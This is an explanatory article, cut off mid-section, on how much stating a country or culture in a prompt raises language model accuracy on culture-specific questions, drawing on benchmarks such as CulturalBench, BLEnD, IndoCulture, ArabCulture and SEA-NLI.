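# How much naming a culture in the prompt raises language model accuracy on culture-specific questions, and what the gain says about what models know

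## What does it mean to state a cultural frame?

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that replies to what a user types (the prompt). The right answer to many questions people ask these models depends on the place. The emergency telephone number, the end of the tax year and the usual lunch vary by country, and users often don't say which country they mean. Models tend to do better on these questions when the prompt names the country or culture. The size of the improvement differs widely between studies, and researchers disagree about what it reveals about a model's knowledge.

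Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green, while the variety common in English-speaking countries is orange. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese for the colour of a pumpkin, in one word. It answered "orange", but when they asked about the colour of a pumpkin in Japan, it answered "green". They compare this with a habit that Matsuki, Hino and Jared documented in 2021 among Japanese learners of English, who often call a pumpkin green but say orange when the question is about America.

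A stated frame is wording in the prompt, such as "in Japan", that names the culture, country or region for which the answer should hold. A question with a stated frame is a framed prompt, and the same question without it is an unframed prompt. The gain is accuracy on framed prompts minus accuracy on unframed prompts, in percentage points. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right unframed and 80 right framed, the gain is 30 points. The gain is negative if accuracy is lower on framed prompts. A model's default culture is the one whose answer it gives when the prompt names none. The answer "orange" suggests that GPT-4o's default here was not Japan, even in Japanese.

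GPT-4o could produce the Japanese answer, so a missing fact does not explain its first reply. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between retrieving a fact and selecting the place whose facts are wanted, both of which a model has to do. Its example is a model that "knows" the drinking age in Indonesia but gives the American one when asked in Indonesian. The example is awkward because the age is 21 in both countries, as the paper notes elsewhere. When an answer is right for two places, which is called a coincident answer, a scorer cannot tell from it which country the model selected.

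The same distinction can be drawn from a model's answers. Elicited knowledge is information that appears in the answers to a given prompt, while latent knowledge is information that the model has but the prompt does not bring out. For example, the green pumpkin was latent under the plain Japanese question and became elicited once the prompt mentioned Japan. One right answer could also be a lucky guess, and it is disputed whether a gain over many questions demonstrates latent knowledge.

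### Forms of a stated frame

Researchers have worded the frame in several ways. Veselovsky and colleagues, for example, put a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" before the question. One of their questions is about the most common alcoholic drink "around here", with rakı and whiskey as the options. The frame describes the user, and the model has to infer that "around here" means Turkey.

Other researchers name the culture in the question itself. For *BLEnD*, a test of everyday knowledge, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) took templates such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" and replaced "your country" with a country's name. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) often names the people instead, as in a question about what Singaporeans use to reserve seats (a packet of tissues).

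A frame can also be a bare label. Mor-Lan and colleagues used "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" in one of their experiments. In *IndoCulture*, Koto, Mahendra and colleagues (2024) tested models on customs in eleven Indonesian provinces by asking which of three continuations fits a given sentence. One of their templates opens with "Location:" and a place name, and another begins "Given [the place] as the location context". They ran each question with no place, with "Indonesia" and with the province, because a frame can be true but too broad to help much, as when a question about what a groom in Aceh wears at his waist names only Indonesia.

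The last common form assigns the model a role. Myung and colleagues used two prompts for short answers, one of which told the model to act as a person from the country in question explaining its culture to a foreigner. The model therefore had to imitate a person as well as provide information. Their published scores average this prompt with a direct one, so they do not show whether the role helped. A related form requests an answer suited to someone living in the country, without telling the model to pretend to be that person.

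Some wordings identify the culture in question more clearly than others. A person who lives in Turkey may be asking about somewhere else, but a question about lunch "in Turkey" is clearly about Turkey.

Asking in the local language does not state a frame, though it may suggest a place. Mor-Lan and colleagues point out that French is an official language of 29 countries. If a user asks for the emergency number in Spanish, "911" is correct in Mexico but wrong in Spain, where the number is 112. Japanese points to a single country far more clearly, yet GPT-4o still gave the orange pumpkin. Veselovsky and colleagues' explicit–implicit gap compares an English prompt that states the country with a local-language prompt that does not. Because both language and frame change, this gap is closely related to the gain but is not the same quantity. They also tried an intermediate prompt that states the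 language the user is speaking but no country.

A cue is a still weaker frame that suggests a culture without naming it, through a detail such as a dish or a currency. For Turkey, Veselovsky and colleagues placed one of four words before the question: baklava, Istanbul, lira or nazar (an amulet against the evil eye). The boundary between suggesting a culture and naming it is not sharp. "Istanbul" comes close to naming the country, while "lira" has been the currency of several.

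### Scoring the answers

To compute a gain, researchers need a key that gives the right answer for each culture and a rule for matching the model's reply to that answer. The rule determines the chance level, the accuracy that guessing alone would produce.

Chance accuracy on a multiple-choice question is 50% with two options, 33.3% with three and 25% with four. Models sometimes pick an option because of its position, so Veselovsky and colleagues, who used two options, asked every question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. A model that always picked the first option would then score exactly 50%.

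Unframed accuracy can, however, fall well below chance. In two of their question sets, on personal names and on cities, one option is American and the other is local, so a model that always chose the American option would score zero on the questions about Turkey. The gain on two-option questions can therefore exceed 50 points.

The choice of wrong options matters as much as their number. Myung and colleagues took their wrong options from answers that people in other countries gave to the same question, using at most one from each country. Each wrong option is a reasonable answer somewhere else, so the country's name provides almost all the information needed to choose.

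When the wrong options are less well matched, the name can reveal the answer. Chiu and colleagues showed this by ignoring the question and picking whichever of the four options was closest to the country's name. They measured closeness with a text-embedding model, which turns words into lists of numbers so that related words lie close together. This method got 40.4% of the questions right, compared with 25% expected by chance. A language model could score well above chance on such a test by associating chopsticks with China, without using the question.

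To address this, they made a harder version of the test by splitting each four-option question into four separate true-or-false judgements and giving credit only if the model got all four right. A guesser equally likely to say "true" or "false" would get credit 6.25% of the time. Most of the questions have one true option, and on those a guesser who said "true" only a quarter of the time would reach about 10.5%, which is still low. OpenAI's o1, the best of the models they tested, fell from 89.6% on the multiple-choice version to about 61% on the harder one, though both tested the same facts and the human baseline was 92.4% on each. A large part of what looks like cultural knowledge in a multiple-choice score may therefore come from the format.

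Completion by likelihood dispenses with lettered options. A language model assigns a probability to any string of text, and Koto and colleagues used this directly. Given an opening sentence *s*, a location *l* and three candidate continuations *c*, they counted as the model's answer the continuation with the highest value of

log P(*s* followed by *c* | *l*).

Chance accuracy is 33.3%, as in Koto and colleagues' multiple-choice version. The method suits models that follow instructions poorly, since a model only has to assign one text a higher probability than another. However, a text's log probability is a sum over its words, so a long or unusually worded continuation scores lower whether or not it is true. Koto and colleagues could not apply the method to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because they had no access to those models' probabilities for whole texts.

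Completion and multiple choice can rank models differently. When the prompt named the province, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 Instruct scored 52.2% by completion and 73.3% by multiple choice. Komodo, a smaller model built for Indonesian, scored 46.1% by completion and 36.1% by multiple choice, close to guessing.

Free answers are closest to ordinary use, and their chance level is close to zero for most questions, but they are harder to mark. Myung and colleagues usually collected answers from five local people per question. They counted a reply as correct if it contained any of those people's answers, after reducing words to their basic forms. This generous rule accepts some answers that different cultures share. In at least eight of the sixteen countries and regions, "Christmas" is an accepted answer for the holiday on which families reunite. The answer key is also less certain than a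 legal fact, since on average about three of the five people agreed on the most common answer.

Mor-Lan and colleagues used a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge the answers. They checked 80 of its judgements by hand and agreed with 92%. Marking errors that are equally common in framed and unframed answers largely cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, but some errors are more common in one set. For example, when asked in Korean for the international dialling code, one model replied that it depends on the location and listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. A lenient judge would pass that reply because it includes the Korean code, while a strict one would fail it because it doesn't settle on one code. Stating a frame removes the reason for such lists, so strict judging would produce a larger measured gain from the same replies.

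Free-form answers can also be used to check the other formats. Koto and colleagues had three models write out and explain their answers to 200 of the questions, then graded them by hand. Merak, a small Indonesian model, dropped from 53.2% on the full multiple-choice test to 29.5%. Llama-3 and GPT-4 dropped far less, to about 70% each. For Merak, the weakest of the three, the multiple-choice score was a poor guide to the quality of its written answers.

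### Benchmarks that name the country in every question

CulturalBench and BLEnD are two well-known benchmarks that test what models know about cultures. CulturalBench has 1,696 questions on 45 countries and regions. At least four of five local annotators agreed on the answers to each question. BLEnD applies 500 question templates to 16 countries and regions in 13 languages, producing about 52,600 questions with answers.

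Every question in both benchmarks specifies its country or people, so they measure accuracy only on framed prompts. Calculating the gain also requires accuracy on unframed prompts. Mor-Lan and colleagues write that such benchmarks "act as an oracle", removing the ambiguity that an ordinary user's question would contain. Veselovsky and colleagues describe framed tests as measuring capability, and unframed tests as closer to the way people use chatbots.

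A framed score is informative on its own. On BLEnD's short questions, the models averaged 79.22% for the United States in English and 12.18% for Ethiopia in Amharic. All those prompts named the country, so ambiguity about the place cannot explain the difference. Missing facts and weak Amharic are more likely causes. These scores do not show how the models would have done if the prompts had not named the country.

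To test questions without a stated culture, Veselovsky and colleagues had GPT-4o delete every mention of a country from part of CulturalBench, so that a question about common lunches in India became one about common lunches. They then paired the correct answer with each wrong option in turn. Deleting the country changes the meaning of the question, because a question about common lunches has no single right answer. The answer key still lists the Indian answer, and the model has at most the language of the prompt as a clue to which country is meant.

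BLEnD's original templates would not solve the problem, because they use the phrase "your country" and a language model doesn't have one. Mor-Lan and colleagues told their question writers to avoid that phrase for the same reason.

### "Cultural prompting" and value surveys

Many papers call the stated frame "cultural prompting". The term comes from *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024. They gave five OpenAI models ten questions from international values surveys, first telling the models to respond as an average human being, then as an average human being born and living in a named country. They did this for 107 countries and territories, and proposed the second instruction as a way for users to reduce a model's Western bias. Veselovsky and colleagues later applied the term to their own framed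 prompts, whose questions have right and wrong answers.

Questions in value surveys have no correct answer, so results from them do not measure accuracy. Tao and colleagues used ten such questions, including whether greater respect for authority would be good, bad or neither. They placed each model's replies on a two-dimensional map of cultural values and measured the distance to the point for each country's survey respondents. Naming the country cut GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57, but for Finland it raised the distance from 0.20 to 2.43. These are distances from a population's average opinion and do not convert into percentage points of accuracy. The same holds for the results of two other studies. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) found that an explicit cultural perspective brought ten models closer to local respondents than the local language did.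 *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* (Jia, Lam and Wang, 2026) varied language and named country separately in a study of attitudes to depression. A model might know what people in a country eat for breakfast and still misjudge how they feel about authority. *CultureMine* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 375 papers, lists cultural knowledge and the prediction of survey answers as separate capabilities.

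## How large is the gain when nothing else in the question identifies the culture?

Veselovsky and colleagues (preprint April 2025; final version in *Findings of ACL 2026*) built a test mostly from questions that contain no dish, festival or place that would identify the country. It remains the main measurement of how much naming the country helps with such questions. Every model they tested scored higher in English with the country named than in the local language without it, by 7 to 68 percentage points.

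### The questions and the models

The test covers Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States. It has 11,974 items, each with two options, from four sources.

In the names questions, the user asks "Which of the following names is most likely to be my name?" and the model chooses between an American name and a local one, such as Bill and Sergey. The researchers paired names of the same gender and nearly the same popularity from lists of the 100 most common male and female names in each country. Their source had no list for Bangladesh, so they had GPT-4o produce one. In the cities questions, the user asks where they most likely live, and the options, such as Chicago and Istanbul, come from each country's 20 largest cities.

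OpenAI's o1-preview generated another set of questions from a few examples about food, drink, traditions and laws. This set includes the question about the most common alcoholic drink "around here". The remaining 11% of the questions come from CulturalBench, with the country names removed.

The paper describes one option as always American. This is clearly true for names and cities, but the CulturalBench questions kept their original wrong options, some of which would be odd answers in any country.

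GPT-4o translated the questions into Bengali, French, Russian and Turkish. The researchers then asked the models each question in English and in the local language, with and without naming the country. They set the models to give their most probable answer instead of sampling at random.

The seven models, all designed in 2024 or earlier, are GPT-4o, two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and Aya Expanse, a model built to be multilingual. The smaller Llama appears twice, as a base model (trained only to continue text) and as an instruction-tuned model (trained further by Meta to follow instructions). In the models' names, "8B" stands for eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

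### The formula and the range of results

The explicit–implicit gap is a difference between two accuracies:

gap = E[1{ŷ(*c* ∘ *q*) = *y*}] − E[1{ŷ(*q*′) = *y*′}]

Here *q* is the question in English, *c* is the sentence stating the country, and ∘ joins the two. *q*′ is the same question in the local language. ŷ is the model's answer, and *y* and *y*′ are the correct answers in each language. The expression 1{…} equals 1 when the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all questions.

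For Bangladesh, Gemma-2-9B got 89.4% of the framed questions right and 62.8% of the unframed ones. The gap of about 27 points matches the published value. Both accuracies come from a table for a different experiment in the same paper. Subtracting the accuracies in that table gives 34.5 points for Russia, where the published gap is 39, and 36 for Turkey, where it is 38, so individual values are uncertain by a few points.

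In the preprint, Veselovsky and colleagues defined the gap using the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. A correct option with a probability of 0.6 would count as 0.6 under that definition and as 1 under the later one. Both versions quote the same gaps in the text, so the correction probably changed the formula and not the calculation.

The published gaps, in percentage points, are:

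| Model | Bangladesh | France | Russia | Turkey | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 68 | 28 | 13 | 24 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27 | 34 | 39 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 18 | 24 | 16 | 23 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 57 | 53 | 23 | 44 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 46 | 32 | 47 | 20 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 11 | 25 | 9 | 11 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 34 |

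Only two of the 35 values are below 10 points. Outside the United States, the median is 24 points, and GPT-4o's gaps range from 7 to 15 points.

Aya's 68-point gain for Bangladesh is an outlier. It means Aya got at most 32% of the Bengali questions right when no country was stated, while guessing would have given 50%. Aya must have favoured the wrong option or often failed to give a usable answer. It gave no valid answer to between 11% and 18% of questions without a stated country, depending on the set. If most of those failures were in Bengali, they would explain much of the low score, and the gain would partly measure how badly Aya handles Bengali.

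The gap varies between models mostly because their scores vary when the prompt doesn't name the country. In the appendix's averages for each model, six of the seven scored between 85% and 90% with the country named, and Aya scored 76%. Without it, scores ranged from 54% to 78%. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B matched GPT-4o when the country was named (89.8% against 89.2%) but trailed it by 22 points when it wasn't. On this fairly easy test, GPT-4o was better at guessing which country the user meant but showed no greater knowledge of the countries once the prompt named them.

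### Results by type of question

For Gemma-2-9B, the paper also gives accuracy by source of question:

| Questions | Share of items | Unframed | Framed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 28% | 46.6% | 100.0% | 53.4 |
| Names | 32% | 55.2% | 91.4% | 36.2 |
| Generated by o1-preview | 28% | 48.4% | 84.4% | 36.0 |
| CulturalBench | 11% | 74.2% | 88.2% | 14.0 |

The difference is largest for cities, where the unframed question, "In which city do I most likely live?", has no definite answer. The language of the question offers a clue, since most people who write in Turkish live in Turkey, but Gemma-2-9B made little use of such clues and scored slightly below chance. Once the user says "I live in Turkey", answering only requires knowing that Istanbul is in Turkey and Chicago is not. The perfect framed score shows very basic geographical knowledge, and the 53-point rise mostly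 reflects information missing from the unframed prompt.

Names work similarly. "Sergey" is not a wrong answer to the unframed question, because the model has no facts about the user. Setting the question in Russia makes "Sergey" far more probable than "Bill", but not certain, since a man called Bill can live in Russia.

A model can often answer CulturalBench questions without knowing the country. One asks about a common living arrangement for grown-up children. The options are that they move in with distant relatives for education or work, or that they stay with their parents or take their parents in. The second is the better guess for most of the world. Gemma-2-9B got 74% of these questions right unframed, which left less room to improve. The frame raised its score by 14 points, removing only about half of the remaining errors, compared with all of them for cities. The paper gives margins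 of 3 to 4 points around each CulturalBench score, so the rise is real, but its exact size is uncertain.

The generated questions are probably the best test of what models know about local customs. Without the culture named, accuracy is at chance, as it is for the names and cities, but answering these questions takes some knowledge of what people in a country eat, drink or do. Naming the culture raises accuracy by a substantial 36 points. Accuracy with the culture named is still the lowest of the four sets, which may be because the models lack some of the knowledge or because o1-preview made mistakes when it wrote the questions.

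The overall gap therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions. Names and cities account for 64% of Gemma-2-9B's average difference if each question set counts equally, and 69% if each question does. On CulturalBench questions alone, the same model's gap is about 14 points. Veselovsky and colleagues reported somewhat different gains in the preprint: 57 points for cities, 30 for names, 23 for generated questions and 11 for CulturalBench. Cities had the largest gain and CulturalBench the smallest in both versions, but the gain for generated questions differed by 13 points between them.

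### Naming the United States helps in English too

Both prompts for the United States questions are in English, so the United States column compares the same question with and without "I live in the United States". Adding that sentence raised accuracy by 16 to 43 points, with a median of 34, higher than the median for the other four countries. The gain would have been small if models assumed that every English-speaking user was American.

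Veselovsky and colleagues call this result curious and suggest that it comes from the universality of English. People all over the world write to chatbots in English, so the language is weak evidence of where they live, and naming the country narrows the possibilities.

The pattern across models supports this explanation. GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-27B had the best unframed scores, and all three have a larger gap for the United States than for any other country. These models seem to treat a question in Turkish or Russian as evidence of the user's country, so the frame adds less than it does in English, which doesn't indicate a particular country. GPT-4o's 34-point gap may also be partly due to the model often declining to answer unframed questions about names and cities, especially in English.

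Gemma-2-9B scored 52.4% on unframed English questions about the United States, where guessing would give 50%. On a version with five options, one from each country, it scored 21.9%, where guessing would give 20%. It therefore chose the American option not much more often than chance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply default to American answers. When a question offers no basis for choosing, a model may choose based on something irrelevant, such as an option's position, which would produce scores like these.

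### Language and frame change together

The main weakness of the explicit–implicit gap is that it mixes the effect of the frame with the effect of the language. Writing A for accuracy, the gap splits into two parts:

gap = [A(local, framed) − A(local, unframed)] + [A(English, framed) − A(local, framed)]

The first bracket is the gain from stating the country, with the language held constant. The second is the advantage of English when the prompt states the country. If a model reads Bengali poorly, the second bracket is positive and the gap overstates the gain. If the local language helps the model recall local facts, the second bracket is negative and the gap understates the gain.

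Suppose a model scores 60% on unframed Turkish questions, 80% on framed Turkish ones and 90% on framed English ones. The gap between the first and last scores is 30 points, but naming Turkey accounts for only 20 of them.

The researchers ran all four combinations of language and frame but published no full table comparing framed and unframed accuracy within each language. In the main comparison, only the American results clearly hold the language constant. For an experiment on the internal workings of Gemma-2-9B, Veselovsky and colleagues chose local-language prompts because these gave the most consistent local answers when they named the country. This suggests that English had no large advantage for that model.

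The five-option version gives the nearest thing to a same-language comparison for the other countries. It belongs to a set of experiments on translated prompts, so both of its scores are probably in the local language, though the paper does not state this. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy rose as follows:

| Country | Unframed | Framed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 41.8% | 86.3% | 44.5 |
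| France | 23.3% | 86.0% | 62.7 |
| Russia | 28.6% | 91.4% | 62.8 |
| Turkey | 28.5% | 84.1% | 55.6 |
| United States | 21.9% | 84.8% | 62.9 |

These differences are larger than the two-option gaps because the chance level is lower. Framed accuracy barely fell when the number of options rose from two to five, so the model's accuracy did not depend on having only one alternative to an American answer. If both scores are for questions in the local language, stating the country has a large effect separate from that of language, at least for this model.

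In a separate experiment, the prompt named the language instead of the country, using the sentence "I am currently speaking [language]". The gains in accuracy ranged from 6 points for the base Llama to 23 points for Gemma-2-9B. For GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-27B, the gain was within a point of the gain from naming the country. Aya did 7 points better with the language than with the country. The two small Llamas gained far less from the language than from the country.

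The paper doesn't make clear which language the prompts were in, and this affects how to interpret the result. If they were in Turkish, mentioning Turkish added no information, so a rise in accuracy would mean that the model had failed to use information already in the prompt. A rise would be less surprising if the prompts were in English, because the mention would then add information.

This experiment also reports average framed and unframed scores, which do not fully agree with the published gaps. For Aya, the two average scores differ by only 7 points, though its gaps outside the United States average 33. For the base Llama, they differ by 31 points, though its gaps average 44. The scores and gaps agree closely for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. Unusable answers might explain the discrepancy for Aya, but not for the base Llama, which gave none.

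Later work confirms that the language of a prompt still matters even when the prompt names a country. In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) removed the country names from BLEnD questions and asked them in eight languages. They told three models which nationality to adopt, for example "You are a person from Mexico", and measured how well each model's answers agreed across languages, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Stating a nationality raised agreement only from 0.58 to 0.62 for Gemma-2-27B, from 0.41 to 0.42 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.31 to 0.32 for Qwen2.5-3B.

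With the nationality stated, the three models chose that country's answer 58%, 50% and 42% of the time. For the same eight countries, they scored 73%, 70% and 63% on the original English BLEnD questions, which name the country in the question itself. The two sets of prompts differ in both language and framing, so the comparison can't separate the effects of each. But it shows that a model can fail to give a local answer it is able to produce, even when the prompt states the nationality.

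### Tests on newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the explicit–implicit test on models released in 2025 or 2026. Resck and colleagues published in May 2026 but used models from 2024. Veselovsky and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

The closest test on newer systems is by Mor-Lan and colleagues, whose 32 models include GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked questions about topics such as laws and currencies, first without naming a place and then with the place stated. For the questions that named a place, they analyzed how many of the errors were American answers, but did not calculate the difference in accuracy between the two versions. Most of the newer models still gave American answers too often when the prompt named no place, so naming the place probably still raises accuracy, but by an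 unknown amount.

Their questions also have a definite answer for each country, unlike the name and city questions, and the models wrote free-form answers. The gain on such questions could be larger or smaller than the gain on two-option questions, even for the same model.

Two other studies from 2026 vary the stated country on recent models, but neither measures the gain in factual accuracy. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tests whether models use the measurement units customary in the user's culture. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) concerns values, so its questions have no correct answers. However, it varies the stated country and the prompt language separately on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance by putting "I am from India" in both an English prompt and one in the local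 language. The same design with factual questions would measure the gain from naming a country separately from the effect of changing the language.

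## How large is the gain when the question already contains local details?

Veselovsky and colleagues' questions contained few clues to the country besides their language. When local people write questions about their own customs, they usually also mention a dish, a ceremony or the name of a people. Adding a place name to such questions changes accuracy much less. GPT-4 and GPT-4o gain 1 to 7 points, and some other models lose accuracy.

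### Clues in the question

For IndoCulture, Koto and colleagues hired two long-term residents from each of eleven Indonesian provinces. The residents wrote an opening sentence, a correct second sentence and two wrong ones, made by changing a cultural object or activity in the correct one. Another resident of the same province then answered each item, and the researchers discarded any this person got wrong. After further editing, 2,429 items remained. On the multiple-choice version, GPT-4 scored 69.1% with no place named, 71.8% with "Indonesia" and 75.9% with the province, a total gain of 6.8 points.

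*Commonsense Reasoning in Arab Culture* (Sadallah, Tonga and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same method for 13 Arab countries. Its test, ArabCulture, has 3,482 items in Modern Standard Arabic, the written standard that Arabic speakers share. With instructions in English, GPT-4o scored 88.5% when the prompt named no place, 89.6% when it named a region such as the Levant, and 90.0% when it named both the region and the country, a total gain of 1.5 points.

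In both tests, the opening sentence often identifies the culture. One IndoCulture item begins "Aldia wore traditional Acehnese clothing at his wedding", and the answer choices are three blades he might have worn at his waist: a rencong (an Acehnese dagger), a machete or a sikin. The word "Acehnese" already identifies the province of Aceh, so the line "Location: Aceh" adds no information. An item from Papua describes its main character as a Korowai, one of Papua's peoples.

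ArabCulture has similar items about food. In one example from Sadallah and colleagues, Asmaa prepares koshari for lunch, and the model must choose whether she adds hot sauce and tomato sauce, taro, or peas. Koshari is one of Egypt's best-known dishes. The label "Egypt, Nile Valley" adds little for a model that already knows how people serve it, and may not help a model that doesn't.

The language of a question is also a clue, since most people who write in Indonesian live in Indonesia, and Arabic narrows the choice to around twenty countries. Sadallah and colleagues list "location leakage" as a limitation of their test. Landmarks, national events and other details reveal the place in some unframed prompts, which makes it hard to isolate the frame's effect. They don't report separate results for items without such clues, where the gain may be larger.

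The unframed scores show how much the models could do without a stated place. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the items and guesses among three options on the rest. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/3.

GPT-4's 69.1% corresponds to a *k* of about 54%, and GPT-4o's 88.5% to about 83%.

High unframed scores also leave less room for improvement. The frame removed about 22% of GPT-4's errors on IndoCulture and 13% of GPT-4o's on ArabCulture, so the two gains are closer when measured as a share of errors than in points (6.8 and 1.5). By comparison, it removed all of Gemma-2-9B's errors on Veselovsky and colleagues' city questions.

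### Country, region and province

Naming Indonesia in the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy on IndoCulture by 2.7 points, and naming the province instead raised it by another 4.1. Llama-3 70B Instruct gained 0.8 points from the country and 4.0 more from the province. The country's name adds little because the questions are already in Indonesian and describe Indonesian life. The province can add more because customs vary within the country, which has over 1,300 recognized ethnic groups.

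Koto and colleagues designed the items to depend on these differences. The question writers chose wrong options that could be right in another region, and annotators classed 76% of the items as specific to one province. In an item from North Sumatra, two colleagues, Posan and Rita, have mothers from the same clan. The options are that they may marry, may marry under certain conditions, or may not marry. Marriage rules differ within Indonesia, so naming the province helps by pointing to the Batak, a people of North Sumatra for whom clan membership restricts marriage. A well-informed model might still infer that the two are Batak from their names and the word for clan.

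If the province's name helped only on province-specific items, GPT-4's gain on those would be about 9 points (6.8 divided by 0.76). The paper reports province-specific items separately only for prompts that name the province, so its results can't confirm this.

On ArabCulture, naming the country as well as the region helped little. With English instructions, adding the country raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 0.4 points. With Arabic instructions, naming the region alone raised its accuracy from 88.5% to 91.9%, and adding the country lowered it to 91.1%.

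Many of the customs in ArabCulture extend across borders, which probably explains the difference from IndoCulture. Sadallah and colleagues state that 46% of the items are specific to one country, but their figures for each region imply about 36%. The share for Jordan is only 6%. One Algerian item asks whether Karim eats his couscous with bread, meat sauce or soup. People eat couscous throughout North Africa, so naming the region may help as much as naming the country. Naming a more specific place helps only if the answer varies within the larger area and the question hasn't already identified the place.

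The model also has to know the local custom. With the province named, GPT-4 answered 89.4% of the province-specific items from Bali correctly, but only 63.7% of those from West Sumatra. Koto and colleagues suggest that models have more text about Bali to learn from because it is a famous tourist destination. Naming West Sumatra can't supply facts the model never learned, so a small gain may reflect missing knowledge as well as clues in the question.

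### When naming the place lowers accuracy

Llama-3.3-70B did worse on ArabCulture as the prompt gave more detail about the place. With English instructions, it scored 75.4% with no place named, 74.0% with the region, and 71.2% with the region and country. The total drop of 4.2 points is about 146 questions, far more than random variation would explain.

The fall depends on how the researchers asked the questions. With Arabic instructions, the same model scored 78.4%, 77.8% and 78.8% on the same items. When they kept the English instructions but compared the probabilities of the three full sentences, its accuracy rose slightly with the frame, from 39.9% to 41.1%. The place name therefore doesn't seem to worsen the model's knowledge of Arab customs. More likely, the longer English prompt affects how it chooses among lettered options.

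Results for the other models were also mixed. With English instructions and multiple-choice questions, naming the region and country raised accuracy for 15 of 34 models, lowered it for 14 and left it unchanged for 5. The changes ranged from a gain of 6.4 points to a loss of 6.1. Several models scored close to 34% under every frame, barely above chance, so their results are weak evidence of how much a place name helps.

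GPT-4o's gain of 1.5 points also depends on the language of the instructions, and was 2.6 points when they were in Arabic. A difference of a point or two between studies could easily come from choices like this.

### Adding facts as well as a name

*SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts that only name a culture with prompts that also give information about it, using a test that covers eight Southeast Asian countries. The model reads a premise, which it must treat as true, and decides whether a second sentence follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, Dan buys a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, and the second sentence describes his purchase as bedding. The correct label is "contradiction", because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian.

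The test has 2,160 items, each in English and a local language. Unlike the items in IndoCulture and ArabCulture, these were drafted by a model. GPT-5.2 worked from Wikipedia material, and native speakers checked and corrected the results. The hard set consists of items that GPT-5.2 rewrote because simpler programs had solved the earlier versions.

The scores are weighted F1, so changes in them are not percentage-point gains in accuracy. For each label, F1 combines how often the model is right when it uses the label with how many of the label's true cases it finds. Weighted F1 averages these scores over the three labels, giving more weight to more common labels.

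For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the scores were:

| Prompt | Normal set, local languages | Normal set, English | Hard set, local languages | Hard set, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No culture named | 87.2 | 87.1 | 76.9 | 76.5 |
| Culture named | 87.1 | 87.9 | 76.4 | 76.0 |
| Culture and topic named | 87.8 | 88.2 | 75.9 | 77.6 |
| Culture named, with topic summary | 90.0 | 91.5 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| Culture named, with step-by-step reasoning | 84.6 | 86.1 | 75.7 | 76.2 |

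Naming the culture, which the researchers call a cultural persona, had almost no effect. They also tested a version of Gemma adapted to Southeast Asia. Across the two models, the change ranged from −0.6 to +1.4, and the score fell in six of eight comparisons. Both increases were on English items in the normal set, where the language gives no hint of the country. The missing hint can't fully explain these increases, because the persona lowered both models' scores on the hard English items, which lack the same hint.

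Many premises already identify the culture, so naming it adds little information. Dan's fruit stall is Thai, and one item in the hard set mentions grilled food in the style of Isan, a region of Thailand. Missing knowledge probably also limits the gain. Without a persona, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong label in both languages on 11.4% of items, only in the local language on 4.4%, and only in English on 4.8%. Chomphooyod and colleagues interpret failure in both languages as a lack of cultural knowledge, though poor reasoning could also cause it.

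Adding both the culture's name and a short summary of the topic to the prompt raised the score in all eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 4.8 points. The researchers suggest that such context helps models retrieve knowledge they already have. But a summary also supplies facts, so a model told that Golden Pillow is a durian variety can label Dan's purchase correctly even if it has never seen the name before. GPT-5.2 wrote the items from summaries of this kind, so the added text probably contains the relevant fact, and the improvement doesn't show how much the models knew beforehand.

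In seven of eight comparisons, the models scored lower when asked to reason step by step than when the prompt named the culture and asked for a direct answer. The largest drop was 2.5. The models chose "neither" too often. On local-language items, the adapted Gemma gave that label to 146 true contradictions when it answered directly and to 229 when it reasoned first. Chomphooyod and colleagues found that, when reasoning, the models tended to treat differences in wording as missing information.

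### Naming the region twice

A recent competition allowed a comparison in which the question itself names the place. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended BLEnD to 33 language-culture pairs and invited teams to submit systems to answer its questions. One track required short answers, and the other gave four options, each typical of a different country or region.

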